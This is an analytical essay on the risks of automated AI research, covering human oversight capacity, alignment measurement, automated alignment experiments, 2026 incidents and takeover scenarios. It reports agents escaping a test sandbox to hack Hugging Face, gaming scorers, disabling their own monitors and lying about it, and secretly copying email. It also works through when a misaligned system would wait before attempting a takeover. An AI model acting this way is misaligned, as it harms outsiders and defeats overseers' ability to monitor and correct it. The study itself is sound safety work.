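Lermen, a researcher at MATS Research, gives three reasons why automated AI research could end in an irreversible alignment failure. People would be unable to keep up with the volume of work, gains in capabilities would lead to further gains, and capabilities research would speed up more than alignment research.

Ten thousand automated researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second would generate about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 10^8 words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of automated researchers grew with the world's AI computing capacity, which has more than tripled every year, the share would fall to about one in a million after four years.

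A thousand tokens a second is very fast for one agent. At Chan and colleagues' figure of half a million tokens per eight-hour day, agents would produce about a sixtieth as much, even if they worked around the clock. That is still roughly a hundred times more than a thousand people could read, so they couldn't read it all, but they don't need to. The head of a large laboratory relies on summaries, spot checks and colleagues who raise the alarm, rather than reading every notebook.

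AI companies already work this way, with AI systems as the colleagues. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the published figures. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

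Such a small share would be fine if the monitors reliably picked the right 50. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this that includes the human reviewers. They suggest that companies plant faults, such as a hidden weakness in a piece of code, and count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airports already test security staff similarly, by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

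They also worry about a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the backlog would take about two years to clear. A company would surely assign more people in an emergency, and many of the flags might concern the same fault. But reviewers who understand the systems well are scarce, and the agents could keep working in the meantime.

Lermen expects the people who remain to pay less attention, as people often do when watching a machine that nearly always works. If the last five alarms were false, a reviewer will probably click "OK" on the sixth. The monitors could also get worse. Many of them check the reasoning that a model writes out in words before it acts, and that text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. An automated researcher assigned to make models more efficient might find that they work faster without reasoning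 in words.

Chan and colleagues add that people who participate less in AI research could lose the opportunities and expertise to identify and fix problems. This loss would probably matter most when the cause of a fault is unclear. Someone who has only approved summaries for two years may not know which experiment to try when those summaries turn out to be wrong.

### Why capabilities could pull ahead

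Lermen's simplest model of self-amplification is dC/dt = k · C, where C is the ability of AI systems to do AI research and k is a constant. In this model, their ability grows exponentially. He notes that the model ignores bottlenecks.

Even without bottlenecks, though, correction does not get harder over time in this model. At a constant growth rate, a six-month correction spans the same number of doublings whenever it begins. Lermen calculates that "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, already doubles about every 3.7 months. At that pace, six months would cover about 1.6 doublings.

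In a talk on the paper, *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, he describes a much shorter window for action, "maybe just days or weeks". Doubling times would have to shrink for this to happen, which he considers possible. They would also have to shrink further than in the 17-month example, where the final week covers only half a doubling.

His argument about measurement doesn't depend on a growth rate. A model can't solve a hard mathematics problem unless it has the ability, so an automated researcher can keep trying changes and use the score to judge them. A good score on an alignment test doesn't give the same assurance, because a model that recognises the test can behave well only while it is being tested, just as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview during tests, it found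 signs in 29% of the records that the model recognised the test, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing the internal signal of this recognition made misaligned behaviour modestly more common.

Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to measure. For example, they have not settled on a definition of corrigibility, which is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it. By contrast, they can test whether a program runs without first settling a comparable question.

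Models cheat on capability tests as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic result in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. But a company that overestimates a model's coding ability will find out when the code doesn't work and can try again, whereas one that overestimates a model's alignment might find out only after putting it in charge of something important.

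Audience members at Lermen's talk raised two good objections. AI might speed up alignment research proportionally more than capabilities research, because far fewer people work on alignment. Some alignment problems may also have resisted progress because they need exceptionally hard mathematics, at which AI could suddenly become very good. Lermen accepts that automated alignment research might bring big benefits but thinks it unlikely. He expects companies to put most of their computing power into capabilities, because that is more profitable and a company that reserved half for safety would fall behind.

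That seems to be his best answer to the point about small numbers. Once AI does most of the research, how much computing power a field receives matters more than how many people it employs. However, companies choose how to divide their computing power, and governments could influence that choice, whereas alignment would still be hard to measure even if safety research received half the computing power.

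### What automated alignment researchers have done

Two experiments with Anthropic's models show how much AI can already contribute to safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles supervising AI systems smarter than people. A small, weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

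Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their results on a common forum.

The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and they exploited this. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems that the agents had not used to develop it, so the gain was partly real, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to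 distinguish from noise, and they suspect they applied the idea badly.

People had still given each of the nine agents a different direction to explore, which made the search much faster. In his newsletter *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) called choosing directions the only meaningful role people had played in the research. Four months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents needed people to choose directions at all.

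Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents searched for training methods that improved a small open model's results on three to five tests. A method scored above zero only if it improved the results on every test. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more test hidden from the agents.

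The best methods reduced all ten failures on the hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with nearly every failure. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

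Each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people design the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones.

The result most relevant to a fast-moving AI company comes from a smaller trial, in which Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This suggests that a weaker AI system can sometimes repair a stronger one in days. But the early version had already received some alignment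 training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

Monitors detected cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

Both experiments support the view that AI could shorten the search for a fix from months to days. They provide much less evidence about the other steps, because in each case people had already identified the problem and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks, which any model would go through if its company kept improving it. They expect alignment may improve more slowly than capability once failures take days to appear.

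### What automated alignment research still needs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. His 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI systems improve AI capabilities. In the other, people use AI systems safely to get better at handling the next ones. He is most afraid that the first loop will run at full speed while the second is still held up by a few slow humans.

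His goal is what he calls an "alignment MVP", short for minimum viable product. This is AI that safely does every kind of mental work in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could do much of the remaining work. He names three requirements:

- People must be able to tell good alignment research from bad.
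- The AI systems must not be scheming, meaning that they secretly work towards their own goals. Otherwise people need a way to get good research out of them anyway, which Carlsmith considers scary.
- People must provide enough time, computing power, data and staff.

The experiments mostly bear on the first requirement, and only for the research that is easiest to judge. Carlsmith calls this "number-go-up" work, because success means improving a score. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people ask whether an experiment was sound and what the result means. He is fairly optimistic about automating this too, since scientists have a good record of judging such work. The hardest part is conceptual research, where no experiment can settle the question and people have to rely on reasoning. He hopes that a great deal of automated experimental work would produce better ways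 to check conceptual work.

Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is scheming. People would train the research agents partly by rewarding work they approve of, so the remaining errors would tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

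Combining many results is also unreliable when they share the same errors. Suppose three tests each miss a misaligned system 10% of the time. All three miss it only once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they share the same blind spot. Agents built from the same model share training data and habits, so a thousand agreeing studies by them might provide little more evidence than one. A company that treated those studies as independent could become extremely confident in a fix that doesn't work.

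In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because the company might discover the error only after deploying a misaligned system. Their claim is probably too strong for the mild faults that companies already find and correct, but it is more persuasive for a system capable enough to prevent its own correction.

Time remains a constraint even if the research is good. If people get an alignment MVP but not enough time to use it, Carlsmith's answer is simply that they would have to hold back capabilities development for a while.

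### Handing over the decisions

AI companies are handing more of their research to AI. Pistillo and colleagues call this process "Handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. AI agents already write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. Agents also help review other agents' work. Companies have handed over decision-making the least, since people still set the overall direction and approve large training runs and releases.

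Companies face considerable commercial pressure to automate further. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without that wait, an average session would finish in a fifth of the time. As the rest of the work gets faster, a careful human check therefore slows it by a larger proportion.

Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect to complete Handoff, after which no human would direct, review or approve AI research, in 2027 or 2028. The two sources they cite are less definite. In one, an essay, Clark gave a 60% chance, as Lermen quotes him, that AI research will proceed without human involvement by the end of 2028. In the other, OpenAI describes its research plans and admits that it does not yet know how to fully automate research safely.

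Carlsmith uses "hand-off" more narrowly, to mean the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making alignment research safe or good. He stresses that automated alignment research doesn't require a hand-off in this sense. Agents could work without waiting for permission while people evaluated the results and stepped in when they found a problem. That would avoid much of the delay, but it works only if people can still find the problems.

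Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not achieve much by itself. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. Anthropic has said it might require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate to AI, and to measure how often their staff reject deliberately flawed proposals.

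Handoff could also let a fault spread from one generation of AI systems to the next. Agents now generate and filter training data, supply some of the ratings that shape a model's behaviour, and help build and analyse the tests. A misaligned agent could use any of these tasks to make its successor misaligned or to hide the successor's faults. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", and Chan and colleagues write that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Chan and colleagues use a real incident to illustrate how agents can escape containment, but they present the poisoning of successors only as a possibility.

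Current tests might not catch misalignment. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

If a fault spread this way, retraining the newest model might not remove it. The company would also have to examine the data, ratings and tests that earlier agents had produced, and it could not safely leave that job to agents with the same fault. It might do better to return to an older model, if it had kept one from before the fault arose and could identify it. Lermen warns that a strongly superhuman system might prevent its own replacement, but going back would be a hard choice even if the system did not resist. At the end of the 17-month schedule, going back six months would mean giving up a roughly fiftyfold gain in software quality while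 competitors kept theirs.

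## How long companies took to notice and correct misbehaviour in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had acted without permission, often on someone else's computer systems. The dates they gave can be used to measure parts of the correction time, especially how long a company takes to notice a fault.

In the table, a dash marks an unknown date, and "by" gives the latest possible one.

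| Case | Event | Developer found it | Disclosure | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Tests stopped 20 July; training pause announced 18 August |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Reported to the government 10 September | – |
| OpenAI: agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | by 25 September | by 25 September | Run stopped; wider pause by 25 September |
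| OpenAI: agents disabled monitoring | 3 and 6 October | by 20 October | 20 October | – |
| OpenAI: scripts for secretly copying email | a few weeks before disclosure | – | 18 November | – |
| Anthropic: three breaches | from April | 24 July | 30 July | Cybersecurity tests halted 23 July |
| Anthropic: fourth breach | January | August | 9 September | New tests and monitors by 9 September |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July | by 9 October | 9 October | Changes to training under way by 9 October |
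| Google: misbehaviour in a test | May | by September | Confirmed in September | – |

Most of the corrective actions contained the problem without fixing it. Stopping a test prevents further damage, but the model will behave the same way if someone restarts the test. The faults also existed before the events that revealed them. For both reasons, the time from event to corrective action is a lower limit on the correction time.

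### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of an environment that should have been sealed and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It took OpenAI nine days from the start of the attack to find out that its own agents were responsible.

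OpenAI had earlier chances to correct the misbehaviour, according to the technical report it published in August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which supposedly isolated agents exchanged information. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to agents using a message board during a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, so they shut the store down and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents built a new message board.

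The monitoring tool correctly raised a warning on 27 June, but the warning didn't lead to the right decision. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days to understand what was happening.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. A separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems finally alerted the company on 19 July. Responders connected the two incidents on 20 July, after finding login details that Hugging Face recognised as stolen.

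Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that two Anthropic models refused to analyse the attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open model instead. AI can shorten an investigation only if its safeguards allow it to analyse the evidence.

OpenAI stopped the tests the same day it understood what had happened. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Staff then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

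The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of a big chunk of its computing infrastructure (quoted in Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). This fairly describes 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. But the loss was partial and brief, because OpenAI could still delete the agents' accounts and shut the models down.

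### Searches that began months late

Anthropic started looking for similar cases only after OpenAI's announcement. It says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and halted its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, the first in April. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open.

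The search took about a day, so almost all of the roughly three-month delay came from nobody looking. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The quick search also missed a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. AI made a search of that size possible, but people still had to decide to search and choose which records to include.

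OpenAI had similar delays. One of its agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. The company knew about it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it rated "critical".

Outsiders sometimes discovered the misbehaviour. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce reported on 28 September that AI agents had apparently tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Four months after the first attempt, nobody had established whose agents they were, and Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

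### What the agents were trying to do

A company that has stopped an agent still has to find out why it misbehaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to trick the program that scored their work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for answers, but in both accounts the agents' aim came from the test they were taking.

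Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is harder to explain. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". An agent that cared only about its own score would not have risked it. However, a few days of cooperation on one test is weak evidence of a lasting objective.

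The investigators could not trace the source of this inclination. They spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and did not have the earlier training in their remit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a partial explanation from OpenAI's own investigation. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their normal tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. The fault therefore probably predates the first warning in May.

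Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its three breaches within six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. On 9 September, Bogdan and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had misread the evidence in ways that let them justify carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

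In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Bogdan and colleagues restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that another model stopped on its own after realising its target was real. When the researchers reran that case, the model usually continued the attack.

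They found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, had coordinated with other agents or had tried to evade oversight. The company was assessing its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate independently. Finding no goals beyond the task is only moderately reassuring, because the models harmed outsiders while pursuing the task they had been given. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic also found it "very difficult" to turn Mythos 5 away from an attack during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people.

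Two cases from October are harder to interpret. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two agents doing ordinary coding jobs inside OpenAI. One switched off alerts meant for the security team, apparently after reading an instruction not to send chat messages too broadly. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. If they tend to evade monitoring, correction could take longer, because they could also hide a failed fix.

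The case disclosed in November suggests that a correction can cause a new fault. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, though it isn't sure.

### A fault caught before release

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, even though the model was much better at completing tasks. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company finding a serious fault and accepting a commercial cost before customers could use the model.

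OpenAI published the safety documentation for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If the successor no longer has the fault, OpenAI went from shelving one model to offering a corrected one in seven weeks, but there is too little evidence to tell whether the fault is gone. thezvi relays a company's account of its GPT-6.2 Astra agent taking over a group of other agents and locking out a co-founder, but one anecdote is weak evidence of how often this happens.

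Tests before release don't always find such faults. Anthropic's tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 breach, partly because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real. Holding back a release protects only the people whom customers' use of the model would have affected. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was never meant for release.

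### Cases that nobody has published

The known cases are a small and selected sample. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Companies decide which cases to publish, and may favour those that outsiders already know about.

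Disclosure dates also make a company look slower or faster than it was. Google confirmed its case four months after the test, but may have known about it much earlier. In the Medicare case, part of the delay came after OpenAI discovered the problem.

The recent cases that people know about are necessarily the ones that companies found quickly. A fault from October that takes six months to find will not appear in any list until the following April. OpenAI disclosed its September case within five days and the October cases within about two weeks, but these short delays in the table don't establish that companies are getting faster.

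All these agents also left records of unusual actions, which investigators could search once they knew what to look for. A fault that makes a model give slightly worse research advice might leave no such records. However, most of the serious breaches happened in tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This protects customers, but automated AI research would take place inside the companies, and OpenAI's internal agents disabled their monitors in October.

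### The delays compared with the pace of progress

Even at the pace of 2026, models can change a lot before anyone finds a fault. Seven months passed between Anthropic's January breach and its discovery. At the rate METR measured, the company's models would gain about 17 points on its capabilities index in that time, more than they used to gain in a year. By August, Opus 4.6 was an old model, and correcting it would have done little for its successors.

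Progress would be much faster in Chan and colleagues' 17-month schedule, which starts when AI research is fully automated. This table shows how much software quality would rise during delays like those of 2026.

| Delay | Observed in | Rise if the delay begins on day one | Rise if it ends in month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Hugging Face, counted from the attack | 1.04-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 55 days | Hugging Face, counted from the first warning | 1.3-fold | 6.6-fold |
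| About 3 months | Earliest of Anthropic's three breaches | 1.6-fold | 14-fold |
| About 7 months | Anthropic's January breach | 3.3-fold | nearly 70-fold |

The assumption that development continues at full speed makes sense if a company hasn't noticed a dangerous fault, but is questionable if it has.

Better monitoring could make the delays much shorter. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours seen in its breaches, and OpenAI found that the automatic review in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face attack. But another Anthropic monitor, which examines models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 breach because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

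Diagnosis and repair may be harder to speed up. Anthropic revised its diagnosis 47 days after identifying the three breaches, and it still had not found a single root cause. At the end of the 17-month schedule, software quality would rise more than fivefold in 47 days. In a simulated version of the breach, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Opus 5's improvement probably came from general changes in training rather than a fix for this fault, because it already had a published test score on 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the breaches.

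## How misaligned AI systems could take control suddenly

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could still shut down their misbehaving agents once they knew what the agents were doing. In a sudden takeover, misaligned systems would gain the ability to prevent a shutdown before anyone had corrected them.

There are two arguments that misaligned AI systems could take control suddenly, and people often treat them as one. In the first, a single system is so much better than people at strategy and science that it could outwit everybody. In the second, systems only as capable as skilled people would win because hundreds of millions of them were working together. If extra intelligence brought only small advantages, the first argument would fail, but the second would be unaffected.

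### One system that outthinks everybody

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. He lists six abilities that could help: planning, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology, making money and improving its own intelligence. The last matters most, because a system good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five. In his scenario, the system prepares in secret while it appears to cooperate, and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it. By then it might have technology nobody else has, such as machines that build things molecule by molecule.

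*The Problem* explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, expects such a large gap between AI and people. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have far more working memory than brains. AI systems already write text and code much faster than anyone can. The institute sees no reason why AI would lose these advantages once it matches the smartest people. It also expects AI systems to improve themselves much faster than people can, because software is easy to redesign.

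The ten-million figure compares individual components, but a language model needs a huge number of switching operations to write a single word. Even at the 1,000 tokens a second that Lermen assumes for an automated researcher, the system would be less than 200 times as fast as a person reads. It could still get through about six months' worth of reading and writing in a day, though thinking faster would not give it facts that nobody has discovered yet.

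The argument also depends on how quickly a system surpasses humans. If it went from roughly human to vastly superhuman in a few days, people would have no time to react and no comparable system to help them. If it took years, they would have studied and used many systems in between. One critical commenter on *The Problem* says that three years of working with near-human systems would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. The commenter objects less to the weaker claim that AI poses very large risks.

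### Hundreds of millions of systems that work together

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky asks what would happen if a great many AI systems aimed to overpower humanity, assuming each was only about as good as skilled people at planning, programming, persuasion and research.

Karnofsky estimates the number of copies from the fact that creating an AI system takes far more computing power than running one. A company that had just trained the first human-level system would still have the computers it used for training. He calculates that the amount of computation used in training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

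Some round numbers, chosen for illustration, give a result of that size. Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second to work at human speed. A year has about 3.15·10^7 seconds, so one copy uses 3.15·10^21 calculations a year, and the number of copies is

10^30 / (3.15·10^21) ≈ 320 million

If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 32 million. The company could also run 32 million copies at ten times human speed, because the same chips can run either more copies or faster ones.

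Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 20 million automated researchers is lower, but still about ten times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The number could also grow quickly. Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks there could be billions of AI systems in four years if progress continues as it has since 2018. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he expects that they could also outperform the best people at everything and think far faster, in which case both arguments would apply.

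Having many misaligned AI systems makes a takeover easier only if they can work together. People who plot a coup have trouble finding each other, and any of them might inform the authorities. Copies of one model share their training, so they may share the same flaw, and they can exchange messages faster than people can read them. Karnofsky concludes that such a population would threaten civilisation even if no single system was more intelligent than a smart person.

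At first, though, the copies would all be working for somebody. Their owners could give them different jobs, watch them and limit what they can contact. Companies would also sell much of their capacity to customers. That would leave fewer copies doing research, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of misaligned copies, because those serving customers would have had the same training. To take control, the copies would still need a way to coordinate and enough computers that people could not switch off.

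### Why a misaligned system might wait

A failed attempt to take control would reveal that a system was misaligned, and people would probably shut it down. A misaligned system that could foresee this would behave well until it expected to succeed. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well a "treacherous turn". If he is right, years of good behaviour by a system that has never had a chance to take control are weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

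Waiting is risky for the system too. People might discover the fault, or the company might replace the system with one that has other objectives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt now would have a 40% chance of success and an attempt in a year would have a 60% chance. If the chance of discovery or replacement is 2% a month, the system has a 0.98^12, or about 78%, chance of surviving the year. Waiting then gives it a 0.78 × 60%, or about 47%, chance of success, which is better than acting now. If the monthly chance is 5%, waiting gives it only about a 32% chance, so acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when the monthly chance is about 3.3%.

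An accelerating economy would give a misaligned AI system reasons both to wait and to act sooner. Automated industry would make AI systems less dependent on human workers, so a system would have more to gain by waiting. But faster AI research would bring new models sooner, and a system that expects to be replaced in two months has less reason to wait than one that expects to be replaced in a year.

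The timing of a takeover attempt depends largely on whether the system can influence its successors. If AI agents did most of the work of building the next model, a misaligned system might pass on its own objectives, as in the "misalignment cycle" that Pistillo and colleagues describe. It would then lose little when the company replaced it, so it could wait. A system that could not pass on its objectives might act early, while its chance of success was still low. An early attempt could do great harm, but if it failed, people would learn of the fault while they could still correct it. Better monitoring would make a patient system more likely to be caught, but would also give it a reason to act sooner.

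This reasoning applies only to systems that plan months ahead and care about what happens after their current task. The agents in the 2026 incidents did not clearly do either, since their aims seem to have come from the tasks they were given.

### Why the takeover in AI 2027 comes so late

*AI 2027* depicts very patient AI systems. In the scenario, as Eli Lifland describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. Superintelligence, which he defines as AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, follows about a year later.

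The leading American company notices signs that its AI systems are sabotaging alignment research. A committee of government and company representatives then votes on whether to slow down, with a Chinese competitor only a few months behind. The scenario has two endings. In the one its authors thought more likely, the company keeps racing. The AI systems align the next generation to their own goals, and people put that generation to work throughout the company and the government. Robots start building more robots in 2028. By 2030 the AI systems control practically everything and kill almost everyone.

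More than two years therefore pass between superintelligence and the end of the scenario. Lifland says this is because the AI systems are "not in a rush". They first make sure, with extremely high probability, that they could survive on their own. In terms of the calculation above, waiting has almost no downside for them, because they control their successors and people keep giving them more power.

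Two years may be too short for this. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double even during an industrial boom. But the AI systems would need only enough power stations, chip factories and robots to keep themselves running, which could be a small part of the economy.

thezvi distinguishes a visible takeover from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. In *AI 2027*, the killings happen in 2030, but the last good opportunity to correct the fault is arguably the committee's vote in 2027.

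The scenario is an illustration, and Lifland says that any one of its details is unlikely. He recalls giving the kind of goal its AI systems end up with only about a 10% or 20% chance. His expectations have changed since the scenario came out. After METR's November report, he wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that he was "very worried" that humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. That interval runs from November 2026 to the loss of control, so it is not comparable with the scenario's gap of more than two years between superintelligence and the killings. Readers of the post immediately asked what "no longer in control" meant, and an OpenAI employee commented that some people use the phrase for human extinction and others for something much milder.

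### How Christiano's forecast changed

Christiano was known for expecting AI to transform the world gradually. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* cites Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. In such a takeoff, people would have several years of extraordinary economic growth as a warning.

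Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reports that Paul Christiano gave those odds for an AI takeover in which many or most people die, but he gave no date for it. In September 2026, the day after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) gives his reason, which was that fully automating AI research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented.

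In November, Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He began with the claim he considered most important, that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a single person trying to stop the US military. A few days later he gave more precise odds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

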